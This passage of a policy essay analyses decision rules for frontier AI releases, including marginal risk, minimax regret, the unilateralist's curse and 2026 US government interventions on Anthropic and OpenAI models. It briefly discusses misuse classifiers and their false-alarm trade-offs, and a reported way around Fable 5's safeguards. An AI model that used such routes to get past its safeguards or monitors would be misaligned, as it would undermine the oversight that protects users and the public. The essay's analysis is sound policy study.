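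These figures also imply trade-offs. If the two limits mark equally serious harms, a death counts for as much as a serious injury or about $20 million in property. The definition covers one attack that kills 51 people but not ten attacks that kill 50 each. It would also exclude most of the $67.9 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues estimated for public access, because phishing and similar crimes take a little from each of many victims. A limit on single incidents makes sense for a law about disasters, but a developer that used it to decide releases would ignore most of the expected harm.

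GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Companies keep revising these frameworks. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company admitted that its earlier capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it expected.

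Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) records further changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Revising an ambiguous threshold may well improve it, but a company that can move a limit as its models approach it is less constrained than a nuclear operator whose regulator sets the limit. The report also states its main conclusions about misaligned models in words, such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which cannot be compared directly with a limit of 1%.

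Legal definitions may not constrain the company's own rules either. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 that is separate from its own policy. He takes this as evidence that a company can write one document for the law and use another to make its decisions.

### Counting only what a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging models with downloadable weights by their marginal risk. A model that explains how to write a phishing email, for example, adds little danger if criminals already have good templates.

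*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps for assessing marginal risk. The evaluator describes the threat, estimates how serious it is without open models, and examines existing defences. She then gathers evidence of what the open model adds, asks how hard it would be to defend against that addition, and states her assumptions and uncertainties. For threats including cyberattacks and biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to establish the marginal risk. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) notes that the framework sets no exact criteria for the assessment. A developer using it to decide on release therefore has to add a limit, and faces the same problem of choosing a number.

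Marginal risk is the right quantity for a single decision, but the developer also has to count only marginal benefit, which is easier to forget. A developer that compares marginal harm with total benefit will find almost any late release attractive. Suppose a rival's model already brings about nine tenths of both the benefit and the harm that the illustrative table assigns to general release. If the developer reduces only the harm, from 600 to 60, general release is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 60 = 84, up from 30. If it also reduces the benefit, from 100 to 10, general release is worth 3.

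The other difficulty is choosing a baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious biological attack is 2% without AI, and no developer may add more than one percentage point. One developer's release raises the chance to 2.9%. If the next developer measures its model against 2.9%, it can raise the chance to 3.8%. After ten such releases the chance is 11%, although every developer kept to the limit.

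Measuring against a fixed date would keep the baseline from moving. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 does this for biological and chemical weapons by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021. But the framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. That exception allows the baseline to move again. The case for a moving baseline is that a fixed one can require a company to withhold a model even when nine equivalent models are already available and withholding the tenth may protect nobody.

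Developers can even measure marginal risk against models that have not been released yet. Suppose two developers are about to release equivalent models. Either model alone would add 5 percentage points to the chance of an attack, but once one is out, the other adds only 0.5. If each developer assumes that its rival will go ahead, each calculates a marginal risk of 0.5 points, but together they add 5.5. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly in this way partly because they expect their competitors to. Using expected utility does not prevent this, because a developer that assumed its rival would release would make the same mistake in its calculation.

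Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains that the company's risk reports should be candid about the total risk from a model, even when it adds little to the risk from rivals' models. Publishing both the total and the added risk lets outsiders see the total rise, but does not stop it from rising.

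### The smallest possible regret

In decision theory, regret is how much less an option yields than the best available option would have yielded in the same circumstances. Under the minimax-regret rule, the evaluator picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

In the illustrative table, general release is best if the safeguards hold, and limited release falls short of it by 20 points. If they fail, withholding is best, and limited release falls short by 40. The largest regret is therefore 40 for limited release, 600 for general release and 100 for withholding, so an evaluator who minimizes the largest regret picks limited release. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, although the two agree only in special cases. Here maximin would lead to withholding, because it does not count the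 100 points that withholding might forgo.

Economists have developed the minimax regret rule mainly for choosing medical treatments and public programmes. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) discusses the rule in relation to AI, and describes it and maximin as the two most prominent rules for seeking an option that works reasonably well whatever the truth is. The rule is well suited to a developer that cannot justify a particular probability of failure.

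Minimax regret can also be combined with a range of probabilities. If the chance of failure is between 1% and 30%, limited release is never more than 14.2 points of expected utility behind the best option, while withholding may be 93 points behind and general release 154. If the upper end of the range rises to 70%, limited release is still at most 14.2 points behind, but the worst-case rule would switch to withholding. In this example, minimax regret is therefore less sensitive than the worst-case rule to the pessimistic end of the range.

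The main weakness of a regret rule appears when somebody adds an option. Suppose the developer could also publish the model's weights, which would be worth 800 points if the safeguards hold and −20,000 if they fail.

| Option | Regret if safeguards hold | Regret if safeguards fail | Largest regret | Largest regret before the new option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 700 | 600 | 700 | 600 |
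| Limited release first | 720 | 40 | 720 | 40 |
| Withholding | 800 | 0 | 800 | 100 |
| Open weights | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | |

The evaluator now has to pick general release. Nobody who accepts a 10% chance of failure would publish the weights, because publishing them has an expected utility of −1,280. Yet having that option moves her from the cautious choice to a much riskier one.

The switch happens because open weights raise the best possible result from 100 to 800 if the safeguards hold. That adds 700 points of regret to each of the other options in that state, but leaves their regret unchanged if the safeguards fail. As a result, the largest regret from limited release now occurs when the safeguards hold rather than when they fail. General release is 20 points better in that state. Since the evaluator compares only the largest regrets, those 20 points determine the choice, and the 560-point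 advantage of limited release if the safeguards fail no longer counts.

Any new option would have this effect if it is worth more than 680 points when the safeguards hold, but bad enough when they fail that the evaluator would reject it. A manager who wants general release could exploit this by adding a reckless plan with a very good best case to the list. This would not work under expected utility, because each option's score depends only on its own results.

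*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* describes decision theory as starting from a predetermined set of options, so minimax regret doesn't help a developer decide which plans to consider. A defender of the rule could reply that open weights are a real possibility, so giving up 720 points by choosing limited release would be a real loss. But a developer can always think of a bolder plan. The developer could first remove every option with more than a 1% chance of losing over 500 points, then apply minimax regret to limited release and withholding. It would choose limited release again, but it would need a probability and a risk threshold to do so.

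Comparing regrets also requires gains and losses to be on one scale. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a version by Tetenov that makes the trade-off explicit by giving extra weight to the regret from adopting an innovation that turns out to be worse. As that weight rises, the planner needs stronger evidence before recommending the innovation. If the evaluator multiplies every regret after a failure by 3, limited release has a largest regret of 120 and withholding still has 100, so she withholds the model. The choice changes at a weight of 2.5. Arithmetic cannot determine whether a point of lost privacy deserves 2 or 3 times the weight of a point of forgone treatment, and if she thinks the two are incommensurable, she cannot calculate a single figure for regret.

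### Plans that hold up in many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for problems like water supply, where planners disagree about both the future and the probabilities. Analysts start with a plan and use a computer model to work out its results in many possible futures. They look for what the futures where it fails have in common, revise the plan and repeat. They want a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

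*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites this method, along with a study that used a robust approach to evaluate state support for nuclear power in Britain. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes recommendations in a similar spirit. It argues that because AI regulators face deep uncertainty and a lasting shortage of information, they should be able to act early, scale their actions up, and respond quickly as conditions change.

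A small version is possible with the illustrative table. Combining four chances of failure (1%, 10%, 30% and 70%) with three exchange rates between lost privacy and earlier treatment (0.1, 1 and 3) gives 12 futures. The table shows the number of futures in which each option's expected utility reaches a given minimum.

| Minimum acceptable value | General release | Limited release first | Withholding |
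|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| 20 | 6 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 80 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Each option ranks first at one of the three minimums. An evaluator who only wants to avoid a loss will withhold the model, one who wants a modest gain will choose limited release, and one who wants a large gain will choose general release. She therefore has to decide how much benefit is enough, which is close to the question she hoped to avoid. Counting futures also gives them equal weight. Adding six futures with a failure rate of 1% would make general release look far more robust without any new evidence about the model.

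Lempert's method is more useful for finding a plan's weaknesses than for counting its successes. Limited release falls below zero only when the chance of failure is 70% and the exchange rate is 1 or more. The developer can check whether failure could be that likely, or design a smaller first stage that would do less damage if it failed. Neither step requires agreement on a single probability or exchange rate.

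### Steps that can be undone

A simpler way to prepare for surprises is to prefer actions that can be reversed. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI could not have halted the rollout if it had already published the model's weights.

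How much the developer should give up to keep that ability depends on how strictly it interprets the rule. A ban on every irreversible step would rule out open weights forever, whatever good they might do. If the developer preferred the reversible step only when two options were otherwise equal, the rule would almost never apply, because the reversible step usually has a lower payoff. In the illustrative table, its payoff is 20 points lower when the safeguards hold. To decide whether that is too much to give up, the developer needs the option-value calculation, with its probabilities and payoffs.

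Withdrawing a model also does not necessarily undo the harm it has caused. A developer can close a criminal's account but cannot take back what the criminal has already learned. Anthropic's August risk report assesses reversible and irreversible threats from its models separately, for this or a similar reason. Delaying a model's release can also cause permanent harm.

In November 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, described a hold that combines reversibility with a threshold. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build and safeguard their models, so they should ask how to proceed as well as whether to. In a passage of the essay that Johnson (2026) quotes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, he writes that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier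 models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". These are the filters that detect harmful use, and the company had found them below the standard it thought more capable models needed. (The hold is separate from the company's decision to start training its next model at least six weeks late.)

The hold is a conditional rule that bars general release until the filters are good enough. Unlike a fixed delay, it makes the developer wait for the improvement that would make release safer, and gives it a commercial reason to achieve that improvement quickly. Anthropic can also end the hold whenever it likes. But the passage gives no figure for the standard, and setting one would involve a trade-off.

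Anthropic's own results in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrate the trade-off. Claude Fable 5 assessed each conversation for misuse straight after responding. It flagged 94% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as high-priority harms and 78% of all those the classifier had marked as potentially harmful, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. These figures exclude misuse that both systems missed.

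Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a high-priority harm. Among 10 million conversations, the model would catch 940 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 100,000 harmless ones. A more sensitive setting that caught 990 but wrongly flagged 5% of harmless conversations would add 400,000 false alarms, or 8,000 for each additional harmful conversation caught. Zhang and colleagues use the flags as one layer of monitoring, so a false alarm mostly takes up a reviewer's attention. If the company blocked every flagged conversation, false alarms would obstruct security researchers, biologists and other people with legitimate questions. To set a standard for the filters, the company has to decide how many of these people it is willing to obstruct for each harm it prevents.

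Holding back a model also causes losses for as long as the hold lasts. *"I take responsibility"* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months earlier in the year. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that this probably used up much of a lead of several months over competitors. In the illustrative table, filters that cut the chance of failure from 10% to 2% would raise the value of general release from 30 to 86. If each month of waiting reduced that value by 5 points, holding the model back to add the filters would be better than immediate general release for a hold of up to 11 months, but better than limited release, which is worth 68 from the start, only for a hold of less than four.

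The critic at techtrenches.dev also objects that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's delay in training, because the company alone decides when its safety work is sufficient. The same objection applies to the hold on releases. A published standard would let outsiders see whether the company had met it and how many false alarms it had accepted for each harm prevented.

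## Who should decide when several options remain open?

Someone has to choose the standard that a model's filters must meet, and that choice is hard to defend when reasonable people could choose differently. The evaluator with exchange rates from 0.1 to 3 had the same difficulty choosing between general and limited release. Arithmetic could not settle that choice, so it matters who makes it and how.

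### Choosing by commitment

Raz thinks that reasons often only make several options eligible, and that the will then selects one. Chang gives the will a larger role. In *Hard Choices*, she argues that when two options are on a par, a person can create a new reason for one by committing to it. Someone torn between law and philosophy might commit to the financial security of a legal career, which gives her a new reason to choose law. She can do this only where her other reasons leave the choice open, so nobody can create a reason to commit murder by willing it. She may instead drift into law because it is the easiest path or pleases her parents. Chang considers drifting rational too, since it goes against none of the person's reasons.

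On this view, one developer could commit to openness and choose general release, another could commit to caution and choose limited release, and neither would be making a mistake. A developer that opened its model only because a rival had done so would be drifting rather than making a commitment.

It is much less clear that a company may commit on behalf of other people. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang asks whether you have a reason to give Harry the $50 he needs for a Broadway ticket. You may well have one if he is your child or your friend, but you have no general reason to pay for strangers' tickets. Reasons of this kind depend on who made the commitment. If a company commits to openness, it gains a reason to publish the model, but a woman whom the model will identify from her anonymous posts gains no reason to accept that. She could have committed to privacy just as justifiably.

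Chang's commitments also give outsiders little to rely on. Nobody else has to acknowledge them, and a person can drop one the next moment. A promise, by contrast, is made to somebody who can hold the promiser to it. Even if Chang is right about how a choice within the gap can be rational, that doesn't settle who is entitled to make it. A legislature has a better claim than a company because voters can replace it, although the model may also affect people in other countries, who cannot.

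### The unilateralist's curse

If every developer chooses for itself, the most permissive one may decide for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group in which any member can act alone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each judges the value of the action with some random error. If the action is harmful, it still goes ahead as soon as one member overrates it enough. When each of N members has a probability p of making that mistake, the chance that at least one acts is

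1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a release is unsafe, and each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With 20 developers it is 88%. This can happen even if none of them is selfish or biased. Their average estimate of the release's safety would tend to be accurate, but the most optimistic developer determines whether the model is released, and the highest estimate tends to be further above the truth in a larger group. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting. Many other people could have brought them and hadn't, but rabbits still became one of the country's most hated pests.

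The model fits open weights best, because one release is enough and nobody can undo it. The 41% also depends on the developers making their errors independently. If they all relied on the same tests and always made the same mistakes, the chance would fall back to 10%. Where developers disagree about incommensurable values, the one that releases may not have made a mistake, but the developer with the lowest exchange rate would still decide for the rest.

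One remedy is for everyone to defer to the most cautious developer, which gives each developer a veto. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse then works in reverse, as it can in the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. The table compares four rules for five developers. Each developer has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a dangerous model as safe, and the same chance of misjudging a safe model as dangerous. The last column uses the illustrative table's payoffs for general release and its 10% chance of failure, so a wrong release loses 600 points and a wrong refusal forgoes 100.

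| Rule | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of withholding a safe one | Expected loss from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may release | 41% | 0.001% | 24.6 |
| All must agree | 0.001% | 41% | 36.9 |
| One developer, picked in advance, decides | 10% | 10% | 15 |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.3 |

With these figures the veto does more damage than the free-for-all. It would do less only if a failure cost more than 900 points.

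Bostrom and colleagues do not recommend a veto. Their principle of conformity asks each member to become less likely to act alone, or to block alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias. They suggest several ways to do this:

- *Share evidence and reasoning.* This may end the disagreement, but it takes time, and sometimes the information is itself the danger.
- *Correct for being the optimist.* A careful bidder at an auction bids less than she thinks an item is worth, because the winner has probably overestimated it. In the same way, a developer can ask what a release would be worth if every other developer were less keen on it. In the paper's example, true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. A member of a group of two should then act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if it is above 1.
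- *Defer to the group.* A member can keep her own opinion but leave the decision to existing law or to a majority vote. If no vote is possible, she can act as she thinks the majority would want. Even letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias.

If the decision is made by vote, someone must first decide who can vote. Limiting the vote to those able to release a model excludes companies that chose not to build such models because they thought them too dangerous, which biases the result towards release. It also excludes the millions of people whom the release would affect. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for including both groups, and for excluding any member that intends to go ahead whatever the result, but they leave the question open.

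Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history may not support their principle. Daniel Ellsberg, who devised the urn with black and yellow balls, later leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the dissenters who turned out to be right better than those who did harm, and that strong pressure to conform may once have offset the curse. AI developers differ from Ellsberg because commercial pressure already pushes them towards release, and the curse adds to that pressure.

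### Boards, citizens and consent

A vote among developers corrects random errors, but much of the disagreement about openness has other sources. In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, which covers tools that generate fake video, audio and text, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) found that people disagree about how much openness is worth, how large the dangers are, whether restrictions work, and whether more powerful systems will soon make restrictions necessary. Restricting access can itself cause harm by concentrating power in a few research groups and alarming the public without good reason.

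Ovadya and Whittlestone also thought the debate had become polarised because people treated release as a choice between open and closed. A developer can choose what to release, when and to whom. It might publish a paper without the code, reassess the risk every two months, or wait until somebody else replicates the work. Ovadya and Whittlestone warned of a "slow drip", in which each advance is so small that nobody can say where the danger begins, and of defectors who gain an advantage by ignoring an agreement.

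Some have suggested that outside bodies could manage release practices, which might limit misuse without leaving a few laboratories in control. The university boards that review research on human subjects are a precedent. They bring in outside experts and community members, examine riskier proposals more closely, and can suspend studies they have already approved. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a neutral board for the staged release of AI models.

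A board of experts is well placed to settle only some of the four disagreements. It could examine the safeguards and narrow the estimated chance of failure, perhaps enough to exclude general release. But it has no special knowledge of how much privacy a faster treatment is worth. A panel of ordinary citizens, chosen by lot and given time to hear the evidence, would be a better judge of whether anyone could reasonably use a rate below 0.32. If the panel decided that nobody could, only limited release would be left. If the panel split, its members would at least have heard one another's reasons, and the developer would know that its decision overrode a view held by some informed people.

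A more demanding view is that nobody may expose others to serious danger without their consent, however large the expected total. This explains why the taxi driver is wrong to jump the bridge without asking. It cannot work as a rule for model releases, because any one of millions of people with different beliefs and tolerance for risk could veto a release.

People can more realistically consent to a procedure. Someone who loses a fair vote has a reason to accept the result that she would not have if a company had made the choice. When several options are reasonable, nobody can show her that the calculation went against her, so she can fairly ask for other safeguards. The decision-maker should give the people affected a say beforehand and state its reasons, including the trade-off it used. Somebody independent should be able to hear appeals in case the decision rests on a factual error. The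 decision should also have a review date, since both the evidence and the balance of opinion will change.

### The American government steps in

The US government began to take part in these decisions on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the government helps to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare, and technology leaders objected that a voluntary review could become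 a licensing system. The final text states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching off both models for everyone, three days after it had opened Fable 5 to the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which mostly consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases,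 but through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. The department also had to treat use of the model as an export of its technology, although users see only the model's answers. Officials could reply that rivals can train their own models on those answers, a danger Anthropic has often raised.

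Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the order. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 by Amazon and found no danger beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. Stamos works for an AI security company and may not have seen everything officials had, but the government published no evidence that would rebut him.

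Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. Anthropic says government testers found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the case for the order looks even weaker.

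Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI had shown the model to officials for about a month and expected that it might have to stagger the launch. It had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the first group to around 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Officials wanted to find threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before the model was in wide use. OpenAI said the strongest version was better at finding and repairing flaws than at attacking, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. It accepted a phased release because of the remaining uncertainty, but argued that this kind of government process should not become the norm, since it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users who need them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that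 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had no objection to thorough testing but opposed "the government picking the customers".

The government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, less than two weeks after the preview began. Officials finished the framework in early August, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted on 13 October that the White House still had not published it and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

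### Reasons, voice, appeal and review

The government did worst at explaining its decisions. It cited national security to Anthropic only in general terms, and it published no criteria for either company's release. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that the public would not learn how officials evaluate models, who the trusted partners are or why a model passes or fails. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that officials also told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to pause its public reports on models. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a working method of getting past a model's safeguards would help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on a test they had seen. But officials could still publish the level of risk they accept, and explain a decision once the developer has fixed the flaw.

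OpenAI had a say, but Anthropic had none before its models became unavailable. In both cases almost everyone else was left out, including the security teams that wanted the models, the foreign users whom the export order singled out, and the people whom criminals might have attacked with the models' help. Critics mostly spoke for those who lost access, but the potential victims had just as little say. Letting officials help select partners also gives the government part of the power that Anthropic had used in Project Glasswing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* illustrates the danger with a hypothetical case in which only one political party gets early access to a model before an election.

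Companies had no proper route of appeal. A legal technology company sued over the export order on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later, after negotiations with Anthropic. OpenAI had even less to appeal against, because it had agreed to a request. The executive order also creates no rights enforceable in court. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result an involuntary licensing system, and the Center for American Progress, from the other side of politics, reached much the same view. A formal licensing law would normally at least let a company challenge a refusal.

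The record on review dates is mixed. The order limits the government's early access to 30 days but sets no limit on how long a model may stay with trusted partners. Both restrictions in June ended within three weeks, which kept the losses from delay small. But they ended because officials were satisfied, and a slower or more hostile official could have kept them in place longer.

The government may have acted partly out of hostility. Anthropic was already in court with the administration over the military use of its models, and the critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the order was partly a punishment, though nobody has shown that it was. The suspicion matters because one argument for having the government decide assumes that officials make honest mistakes. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous release.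 The chance that at least one approves it is 41%, which falls to about 4% if an independent official with the same error rate must also approve the release. This calculation does not apply to an official who favours one company or wants to hurt another, because that official's errors are not random. Published reasons and a right of appeal are the main ways to detect such bias.

In December 2026, AI companies promised more checks on themselves. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a White House statement issued after officials met Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. Auditors could reveal factual errors if they publish their findings, but these measures would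 not give anyone outside the companies a say in how to weigh the benefits of a release against its harms.

Congress may do more. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats who won both chambers in November plan to investigate AI companies, and that Representative Lori Trahan is revising a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require more disclosure and auditing. A group of business leaders wants the government to have explicit authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions as long as officials disclose them and courts can review them. A law like that could meet all four standards within the United States, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that national laws can recreate the unilateralist's curse between countries. If several governments each decide for their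 own developers, the government with the most favorable view of a dangerous release is the most likely to allow it.
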